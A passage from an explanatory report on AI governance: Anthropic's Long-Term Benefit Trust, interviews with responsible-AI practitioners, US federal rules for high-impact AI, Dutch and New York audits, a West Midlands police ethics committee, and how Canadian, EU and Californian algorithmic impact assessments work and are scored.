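In the trust's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. Critics thought it might leave the trust without real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check its terms.

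Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If that is correct, the trust protects well against outside investors but much less against the people who build the models. In 2023, OpenAI's board lost a dispute in which founders and employees were on the same side.

The trust's visible work so far has been choosing directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Two others, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. There is no public case of the trust removing a director or stopping a model, so nobody outside the company knows how it would perform in a serious dispute.

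### What responsible-AI staff say

Boards meet a few times a year, while employees work with these systems every day. Many companies have staff who look for bias and other harms in their products, and several groups of researchers have interviewed them.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, often from bad press. Staff commonly did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and their employers judged them on measures, such as revenue, that did not reflect any harm they prevented. Support from senior leaders helped, as did building reviews into normal product development. Some interviewees hoped that people in their position would one day be able to halt a launch.

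*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews. The interviewees struggled to get attention when their colleagues were working towards a launch date. Ethical problems were hard to express in the numbers that managers use to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on to make changes. Because few had formal authority, they had to persuade product teams one at a time, and those who pressed an objection risked their careers. People from marginalised groups felt this risk most.

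Engineers outside dedicated ethics teams report similar limits. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Many had spotted a problem but could not get it fixed, and some feared losing their jobs or visas if they pushed harder. The researchers concluded that training people to recognise ethical problems does little good unless they also gain the power to resolve them.

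All three studies rely on volunteers describing their own workplaces, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, so none can show how often companies disregard warnings. But the studies agree, and the *Times* account of OpenAI fits them closely. Employees noticed a risk and raised it through the proper channels, but the release date took priority. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of future AI systems, made the same complaint when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

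### The case for overseers on the inside

The main argument for internal bodies is that they can examine a system earlier and in more detail than outsiders can. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), several of them then at Google, make this argument in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. An outside auditor usually sees a system only after release, when it may already have hurt someone. Insiders can examine the training data, the design choices and the alternatives the team rejected, and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. They can also see trade secrets that a company would not show outsiders. Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and they recommend outside checks as well. Governments have also taken up the idea. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that an accord six AI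 companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for independent board oversight.

These cases support the view that people inside a company can spot problems early. Axon's board kept facial recognition off body cameras before anyone had sold a camera with that feature, and it heard about the drone plan a year before the public did. Amazon's reviewers found the bias in its hiring software while the company could still abandon the project. At OpenAI, two employees saw the gap in monitoring months before the attacks, when no outsider could have known about it.

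The claim that insiders know more is much truer of employees than of boards. Meta's board and OpenAI's directors learned important things from the media because they depended on managers to tell them. A board could reduce this dependence by giving employees a direct, protected way to reach it and having its own staff who can look at tests without asking an executive first.

Early knowledge also did little good when the body could not enforce its decision. Axon's chief executive overrode an 8 to 4 vote, and OpenAI's staff and investors undid a decision that the directors had the authority to make. Internal bodies have succeeded mainly where the company had little to lose by complying, such as when Meta restored posts or Axon gave up a feature it was not yet selling. None of the six bodies in the table is publicly known to have stopped a major product that its company was determined to release.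 A committee that works in private could have done so without outsiders knowing, but a company that wants credit for its overseers could let them publish what they have blocked.

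## How well do governments oversee their own use of AI?

Governments use AI to award benefits, forecast crime and decide who is fit to drive. The people affected usually cannot switch to another provider, so they depend on the government to oversee its own use of AI. Governments do this in several ways. Chief AI officers and governance boards manage AI inside an agency, and public registers list the systems it uses. Specialist ethics committees advise on new projects. State audit offices, which existed long before AI, examine systems that agencies are already using.

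### The US federal rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies, sets the main rules for their use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and aims to get agencies to use more AI and to control the riskiest uses.

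Each agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. Larger agencies also had to convene a governance board, chaired by the agency's second-in-command and including officials responsible for areas such as privacy, civil rights and law. The chief AI officer both promotes AI within the agency and oversees compliance with the safeguards. These jobs can conflict, because an officer who blocks a tool also slows the adoption called for in the memorandum.

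The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that listed uses are high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular system does not meet the definition.

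For each high-impact system, an agency must:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment before use and keep it up to date;
- monitor it for harm and for falling performance;
- train the staff who operate it;
- keep people in charge of it, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
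- let users and the public comment on it, again where appropriate.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a timetable for reassessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the document. The signature identifies someone a court or congressional committee can question later. However, the reviewer works for the same agency, and the memorandum does not require agencies to publish their assessments.

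A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. The intelligence agencies are exempt from all the rules on high-impact systems. Other agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact systems comply or stop using them.

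### What agencies had done by the deadline

US federal agencies listed 445 high-impact AI systems in their 2025 inventories, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 systems in categories presumed high-impact that agencies decided were not.

After the AI risk management deadline for federal agencies, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their answers against the public inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

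| Agency | High-impact systems | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Reported on every required practice; retired four other systems or moved them back to development |
| Labor | 1 | Said it had complied and had paused or dropped anything that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Said safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring one | Gave no information about appeals for either |
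| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Had not met every requirement; removed the label from another system |
| Energy | None in use, after relabelling two | Did not comment |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | Did not reply or publish an updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect, since Veterans Affairs stopped using some systems and other agencies at least reported on their safeguards. But some of this may be compliance only on paper, and the departments that did not report include some with the most power over individuals. One is Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and similar rules had existed since March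 2024.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document-search tool. Changing a system's label is easier than obtaining a waiver, because the agency does not have to renew the decision each year or report it to OMB unless asked. Some of the changes look reasonable, such as the Department of Energy's relabelling of two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that is unlikely to be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, each agency decides whether a system needs extra work that the agency itself would have to do.

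### Registers with gaps

The reporters spotted these changes by comparing two versions of the same public list. Algorithm registers make it possible to detect when an agency quietly changes an entry, which is a good argument for having them. The Netherlands, Canada and New York City also have registers in some form.

The US list grew from 2,133 uses of AI at 41 agencies to 3,611 at 56 agencies in the 2025 edition, one year later, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Part of the growth comes from more agencies reporting. FedScoop notes that early editions were late, inconsistent and sometimes wrong. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory, and the Justice Department acknowledges that its own is incomplete because it withholds some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI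 Use for Law Enforcement*.

A register of AI systems can miss most of what a government uses because agencies write their own entries. In 2024 the Dutch national audit office found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% of them were in the national register, and agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half.

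### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, had begun examining algorithms a few years earlier. The government had no list of basic requirements for them, so the auditors wrote one in consultation with government bodies and published it with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). They then applied it to nine algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). All nine were in use, and the auditors chose them for their effect on the public, level of risk and variety.

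Three of the nine government algorithms that auditors examined met all the requirements. One matches traffic fines to number plates, another helps decide whether drivers are medically fit, and the third checks benefit payments. The other six failed, often for basic reasons. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the judgements were correct. The auditors warned that this could lead to discrimination.

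The failure rate is not an estimate for Dutch government as a whole, because the auditors deliberately looked for risky systems. Most of the failures were missing controls. The auditors showed that the police would not have known if their system was biased, but did not show that it was. They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the agency that pays state pensions stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

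The minister responsible for digital government promised to fix the problems. The police and the migration service were less cooperative, and *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls their response "particularly worrying". The auditors could not make either body change its algorithm. The 2024 count covered AI across government and did not retest the nine algorithms, so it does not show whether they improved.

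### New York City's self-reports

New York is a better test of what happens after an audit, because the auditors came back. In 2023, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office examined how New York City governed its own AI, focusing on the police, schools, buildings and children's services. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Mayor Eric Adams had abolished the post of the city officer responsible for algorithms in 2022. A spokesperson replied at the time that merging the city's technology agencies put it "in a strong position" (City & State, 2023).

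The follow-up, published on 27 August 2026, concluded that New York City had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and convened a steering committee. But it still had no complete inventory and no formal process for handling the public's concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its rules for approving tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias. The Comptroller's office has separately criticised how the city enforces its law on hiring software.

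The city replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but it does not resolve the criticism about self-reporting, because a longer list cannot show what agencies have left out. The City Council has passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026. In the summer the city said it had budgeted for six posts, but it had announced nothing about the office's work.

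### A police ethics committee

Auditors in both places looked at systems already in use. The police force in the West Midlands, the English region around Birmingham, has tried getting advice earlier. Since 2019, a committee of mostly outside volunteers, including lawyers, data scientists and community representatives, has reviewed tools that the force's data laboratory proposes to build. The committee can advise the force to approve, change or reject a project, but the chief constable makes the final decision. The committee publishes most of its papers.

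*A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) reports that the committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. One was a national project to predict who would commit serious violence. At best, 38% of the people the model flagged would have gone on to do so. The committee advised against the project, and partly for that reason it did not go ahead. One police employee later recalled that a coding error had made the model look more accurate than it was.

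For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police and the laboratory, and ten community representatives, and compared their accounts with the minutes. They confirmed some specific changes. For example, the force had a model that predicts which offenders will commit more harmful crimes. After the committee objected, the laboratory removed records of street searches that had found nothing. If officers were biased in whom they stopped, these records could have passed that bias on to the model. A police interviewee said the model worked just as well without them.

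Nobody knows how often the committee's advice changed a project, because no public document systematically records whether the force followed it. One police interviewee could not think of a recommendation they had ignored, and another complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for committee permission they did not need. Committee members were less sure. One hoped that no project was going ahead without their knowledge but added, "I wouldn't want to put my house on it."

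The committee also missed a decline in the offender model's precision, the share of flagged people whom it had flagged correctly. Precision was 38% in 2021–22. The laboratory reported the decline in November 2022, but the minutes contain no comment on it. Oswald, the lead researcher in both studies, has chaired the committee since it began and so had a stake in the findings, though the 2024 study includes plenty of criticism.

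More recent evidence comes from the committee itself, now called an ethics panel. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* credits the panel with changes to a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. The chatbot now tells callers that they are not speaking to a person, and they can bypass it to reach one.

### Advisers before, auditors after

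The committee has the great advantage of reviewing models while they are still in development, when removing a set of records takes little work. Audit offices usually examine a system only once it is in use, and in several welfare scandals that was too late for people whom an algorithm had already wrongly accused. New York City had spent $100 million on MyCity, an online portal for city services, by the time the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the portal's chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent answers.

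Auditors have much better access than the West Midlands committee because they have a legal right to an agency's records. This allowed the Dutch auditors to find out that organisations did not know who had access to their algorithms. The committee can review only what the force gives it. It cannot open an inquiry or check what happened to its advice, and it could lose its funding or political support at any time. State auditors do not need the agency's goodwill to continue, and they can return years later to see what has changed, as they did in New York.

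Neither audit offices nor advisory committees can stop a system themselves, and the West Midlands committee did best when police managers wanted its help. The US memorandum orders agencies to stop using systems that break its rules, but lets them judge their own compliance. Auditing and advice could complement each other if an audit office checked whether agencies had followed their advisers' recommendations. Oswald argues that any national version of the West Midlands model should set out how such audits would work.

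## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an agency must describe a system in writing before using it, including the likely harms and planned safeguards. Advisers and auditors need this description to examine the system, and agencies often have not otherwise written one. Canada's federal government has required these assessments for new systems since April 2020. The EU and California have since written their own versions into law, which differ a good deal in who completes the assessment and who can read it.

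### An idea from environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became US law in January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they build or approve anything likely to affect the environment significantly, such as a dam. The statement covers the expected damage and the alternatives. Traditionally, agencies published a draft, took comments from the public and answered them. Opponents can sue over an inadequate statement, and a court can delay the project until the agency corrects it. But the court cannot stop a project for being a bad idea, because the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law only prohibits uninformed decisions.

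In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute proposed an assessment process for software that public agencies use to make decisions. They drew on environmental, privacy and human rights assessments. Before acquiring a system, an agency would tell the public about it and publish its own assessment. Members of the public could comment, and outside researchers would get access to study the system's effects over time. Anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it.

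Software is harder to assess this way than a dam. Residents of a valley know that a dam will flood it, and they can organise against the project. People scored by an algorithm are scattered and often don't know they are being scored, so fewer of them will comment or sue. A supplier can also update software every month, whereas a dam stays much as its builders planned it.

### The usual steps

Most versions of the assessment follow roughly the same steps. An employer planning to use hiring software would:

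1. describe the system and its purpose, including the fact that recruiters see only applicants above a cut-off score;
2. identify the people it affects, and any groups it might treat differently, such as applicants with disabilities;
3. estimate how likely and how serious the harms are, and whether anyone could undo them;
4. plan how to reduce them, for instance by having recruiters read a sample of low-scoring applications;
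5. consult experts and the people affected;
6. publish the assessment or a summary;
7. revisit it on a schedule and whenever the system changes.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a template for legislators, add two steps used in environmental impact assessments. Screening determines whether a system needs an assessment, and scoping determines what the assessment should cover. The model rules also provide for an expert audit and a complaints procedure. In enacted laws, consultation and publication are the steps most likely to be optional.

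### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's version is the most developed, and the only one here that produces a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, introduced it in 2019. It applies to any system, with or without AI, that makes or helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover about 97 institutions and apply to software that screens applicants for federal jobs, even when an officer makes the final choice. They do not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

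The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what a department has done to reduce that risk. The department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the second set of results. It must update the results on a schedule and when the system changes.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
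|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

Riskier answers add points to the raw impact score. Data carries slightly more weight than the effects on people, so a system that uses a lot of sensitive information can score fairly high even if its decisions are minor.

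If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department may deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, the raw score does not change. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level: up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, assesses a machine-learning model that helps prioritise recalculations of benefit claims. The model had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, received no deduction and was rated level I. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

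### What each level requires

The level determines what the department must do next. The Government of Canada revised these duties in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below lists the duties from the draft of that revision, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
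|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| **Notice to those affected** | Plain notice that a system makes or assists the decision | Same as level I | Notice also directs them to a published explanation | Same as level III |
| **Explanation** | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
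| **Human decision** | System may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same as level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| **Approval** | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* was less strict at the lower impact levels. It required no notice at level I and no special approval at levels I and II. Both versions also require an analysis, from level II upwards, of how the system affects people of different sexes, ages, races and so on.

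### A worked score

Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit. The department's answers give a raw impact score of about 93 points, or 55% of the maximum, which is level III. It also earns at least 62 of the 77 points on the mitigation questions, so it deducts 15% from the raw score. This lowers the score to 46.75% of the maximum (0.85 × 55%), which is level II.

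The main difference is that level III would have required a person to decide every claim, while at level II the software can refuse one that nobody has read. An assistant deputy minister can approve the system instead of the head of the department. Staff don't need recurring technical training, and the notice to claimants doesn't have to direct them to the published explanation. The department must still analyse the system's effects on different groups, give reasons to anyone it refuses and have one expert review the system.

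The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 51% to about 58%. A system with a raw score between 76% and about 88% drops from level IV to level III, so the department needs one expert instead of two and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

There is a reasonable case for some reward, because a department would have less reason to do more than the minimum if careful and careless departments faced identical duties. The reward is also limited, since a system with a raw score of 60% stays at level III however good its safeguards are.

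Letting the deduction remove the requirement for a human decision is much less sensible. Most mitigation points come from questions about data quality, privacy and fair procedure. Good answers should make errors rarer, but a disabled person who is wrongly refused still loses just as much money. The Secretariat accepts a similar point elsewhere, since carrying out a level's duties does not lower the level. A better rule would base the requirement for a human decision on the impact questions alone and let the deduction reduce only lighter duties, such as training.

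The threshold also creates odd incentives. A department with 62 mitigation points gets the full deduction, but one with 61 gets none. A department can reach 62 without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth only 10 points and the other questions are worth 67.

### Who checks the answers

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but for risk questions it means that not knowing an answer can lower a system's score. In the benefits example, unknown answers worth nine points would cut the raw score from 93 to 84, just under 50% of the maximum, and put the system at level II without any deduction for mitigation.

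Departments can also experiment with their answers. An older version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, took at least 35 minutes and kept the answers on the user's computer, so an official could see how different answers changed the impact level before anyone else saw them.

Peer review is the main protection against wrong answers in the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to compare the answers with the department's documents and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that affects the assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with it. The department must publish the review, or a plain summary, before launch. But the department picks the reviewer, who can be a federal employee or a paid contractor, and it can reject the recommendations. Level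 I systems need no review, so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I also avoids the check most likely to catch the mistake.

Departments do not have to involve the Secretariat's specialists either. Benoit Deshaies, who led the specialist team, told Kaye (2024) in *AI Governance on the Ground* that assessments varied in quality and tended to be more robust when departments worked with his team. Earlier assessments often came from IT staff who knew little about law or human rights.

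Publication opens an assessment to scrutiny by people the department did not choose. By August 2024, agencies had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department. Immigration lawyers used these to find out how software was sorting their clients. William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia, was surprised to find a detailed analysis attached to the assessment of a tool that triages work-permit applications. He and other lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

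Legal enforcement is weaker. Mabkhout, a writer on Canadian administrative law, uses the directive as an example of a government instrument that is not truly legally binding. Departments that ignore it can face internal sanctions under Canada's financial administration law, and a government review board can grant exceptions. Unlike the 2018 proposal, the directive does not give the public a formal chance to comment on an assessment or challenge it before the system launches. Claimants can challenge a decision about themselves, but only once the system is in use.

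### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act places a similar duty on some deployers of high-risk systems. Before they first use a system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to a fair hearing. This duty starts in December 2027, like the Act's other duties for the listed high-risk uses.

The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance (Scott, 2025, *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*). Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council that used hiring software would therefore need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The rejected applicant would benefit from Article 27 only if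 she had applied to a public body or a private organisation that provides public services.

The assessment must contain six things, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* sets out:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of what the provider has disclosed;
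- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The last item covers what happens after harm occurs. The provider and the deployer's human overseers are mainly responsible for preventing it. Article 27 does not require the deployer to weigh the benefits against the harm or consult the people affected, although the Act's preamble encourages consultation in some cases.

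A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, or rely on one by the provider, but must update anything that has changed. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office, but does not have to wait for permission. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU's database of high-risk systems, though entries on policing and migration are not public.

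The Act does little to penalise deployers who skip the assessment. Its main list of finable breaches, as adopted in 2024, includes deployers' duties under Article 26, such as human oversight, but not the assessment under Article 27, so any fine for skipping it would depend on national law. An authority can still act against a system that turns out to be dangerous, but the deployer may already be using it on people by then.

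### Overlap with data protection

Many of the same deployers already write a data protection impact assessment. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required one from any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. This requirement covers systematic automated evaluations of people that lead to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The private employer with the hiring software would probably have to write one, even though Article 27 does not apply to it.

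The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and list its safeguards. It consults its data protection officer if it has one, and seeks the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". It does not have to publish the result, but it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead if it concludes that the risk would remain high despite its safeguards. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to 14 in complicated cases, and it can ban the processing.

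The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets a deployer quote or refer to its data protection assessment where that assessment already meets a requirement of Article 27. The deployer of a credit-scoring system, for example, doesn't have to describe the system twice. EDRi and its partners agree that avoiding duplication is reasonable, and they welcome the decision to keep the fundamental rights assessment, which industry had lobbied to remove or replace. They worry that deployers will treat the data protection assessment as if it covered everything and do no further work.

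A data protection assessment is a poor substitute for the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act, because it concerns harms connected with personal data. In practice, according to EDRi, most organisations concentrate on keeping the data secure. But a police force, for example, could use street-by-street crime counts, without anyone's name, to decide where to send patrols. The system might lead to far more searches of people in poor neighbourhoods, and an assessment focused on data security would probably miss this. A market surveillance authority could guard against this substitution by checking that each of the six items in Article 27 has an answer specific to the system's use.

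### HUDERIA and California

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has developed a method called HUDERIA for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its AI committee adopted the method in November 2024 to support the organisation's treaty on AI. Governments and companies can use or adapt the method but are not required to.

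HUDERIA begins with an analysis of the system's context, partly to decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. Assessors then identify the people who might be affected and involve them. They rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. They then draw up a plan to reduce the harms and revisit it as the system changes. HUDERIA gives affected people a larger role than the other methods do, and it covers effects on democracy and the rule of law, which a questionnaire about individual claimants can easily miss. HUDERIA is voluntary, so its influence depends on governments building it into their own rules.

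California instead uses privacy law. Since January 2026, rules from the state's privacy agency have required larger businesses, and others that trade heavily in personal data, to assess certain risky uses of that data. One is the use of automated technology to make significant decisions about someone's job, housing, education, healthcare or access to credit. This applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Software that rejects every job applicant below a cut-off score, with no recruiter looking at them, would appear to qualify. A business could avoid this part of the rules by having someone with real authority review the score alongside other information before deciding.

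In the California assessment, a business weighs the benefits of using people's data against the risks to their privacy, and lists the safeguards. It must complete the assessment before starting a new use, but has until the end of 2027 for uses already under way. It must review each assessment at least every three years. An executive then certifies to the agency that the business has done its assessments. The first submissions are due in April 2028. The agency receives only summary information unless it or the state's attorney general demands the full report. An early draft of the rules would have banned any use whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits. The final version describes restricting or prohibiting such uses as the goal of the assessment, which leaves that judgment to the business.

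### Who reads it, and who can say no

| Assessment | Who fills it in | Who reads it | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada's questionnaire** | The federal department using the system | Peer reviewers from level II; the public | The official who must approve it, or the Treasury Board at level IV |
| **EU fundamental rights assessment** | Public bodies and some private deployers | The market surveillance authority; the public may see a summary | Nothing automatic; the authority can intervene later |
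| **EU data protection assessment** | The organisation deciding how to use the data | Usually only the organisation; the regulator if high risk remains | The data protection authority |
| **HUDERIA** | Whoever adopts the method | Affected people, if the organisation involves them properly | Nothing, unless national law adds it |
| **California's risk assessment** | The business using the data | The business; the regulator on request | The business itself; the regulator can act if it breaks privacy law |

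The organisation that wants to use the system nearly always writes the assessment. Writing it may help staff notice a problem they had missed, but the organisation also has the strongest interest in a favourable answer, so who reads the assessment matters more than the form. Canada does better than the others here because lawyers and journalists can read the full results without asking permission, while a Californian applicant may never learn that an assessment exists.

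Canada's Treasury Board and Europe's data protection authorities have the strongest outside powers to refuse a project before it starts. But a project normally reaches them only if the organisation itself has rated it as very risky, in Canada by scoring it at level IV and in Europe by concluding that its safeguards are not enough. Organisations therefore have a reason to rate their projects lower. Regulators could reduce that temptation by checking the answers in a random sample of lower-rated assessments against the actual systems.

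## Do impact assessments change what gets built?

An impact assessment can change an AI system only if the organisation writes it, it contains useful information, and someone alters or drops the project in response. The evidence is weaker for each successive step. Public records show roughly how often governments publish assessments, and a few close readings show how informative they are. The evidence on whether assessments change AI systems consists of individual stories, with no before-and-after study. The best evidence on whether assessments change projects comes from older assessments of dams, roads and passports.

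### How many Canadian systems have one

Canada is the easiest place to check because federal departments must publish the results of their impact assessments, though they were slow to start. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, an early staff review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, counted five published assessments since the rules took effect in April 2019. The reviewers worked on the policy at the Treasury Board Secretariat but were not giving the government's official view. They noted that the rules applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, that the pandemic had diverted staff, and that many departments may not have known about the rules. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules. By August 2024, 22 assessments had been published.

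In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and noted the "limited presence" of completed impact assessments, but did not count them. They cite a tally by researchers at Western University in Ontario, who found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

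Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because the directive covers only administrative decisions. About 86% of the systems in the federal register are for government employees, and many of them search, translate or summarise documents. Other systems belong to bodies outside the directive, such as the tax agency, which uses AI to look for fraudulent transactions. Researchers would need to know how many systems should have had an assessment to work out a true compliance rate. There is good evidence that published assessments are rare, but much weaker evidence that departments are evading the rules.

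### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues also examined what the public can learn from the register. They sorted the text of each entry using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the algorithm, the agency's procedures and the judgement left to staff. One researcher did the first round of sorting, and all four then discussed and revised it. They did not calculate how often they agreed, so their simple counts are more reliable than their broader conclusions, which are interpretation.

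The entries mostly describe what a system can do and how much time it should save. Most identify the developer, and Microsoft supplied 46 systems. About a fifth of the systems use personal information, but the entries for another quarter do not specify data practices. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes.

One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry hardly explains how officers use the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag triggers a compulsory check or is only a hint. Chinook, a much-criticised tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, is not listed in the register under that name.

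A register entry is much shorter than an impact assessment, so these gaps do not prove that the assessments are equally lacking in detail. The assessment of the work-permit tool was useful to immigration lawyers, but assessments vary in quality. The evidence is therefore mixed on how informative they are, and it comes from very few documents.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

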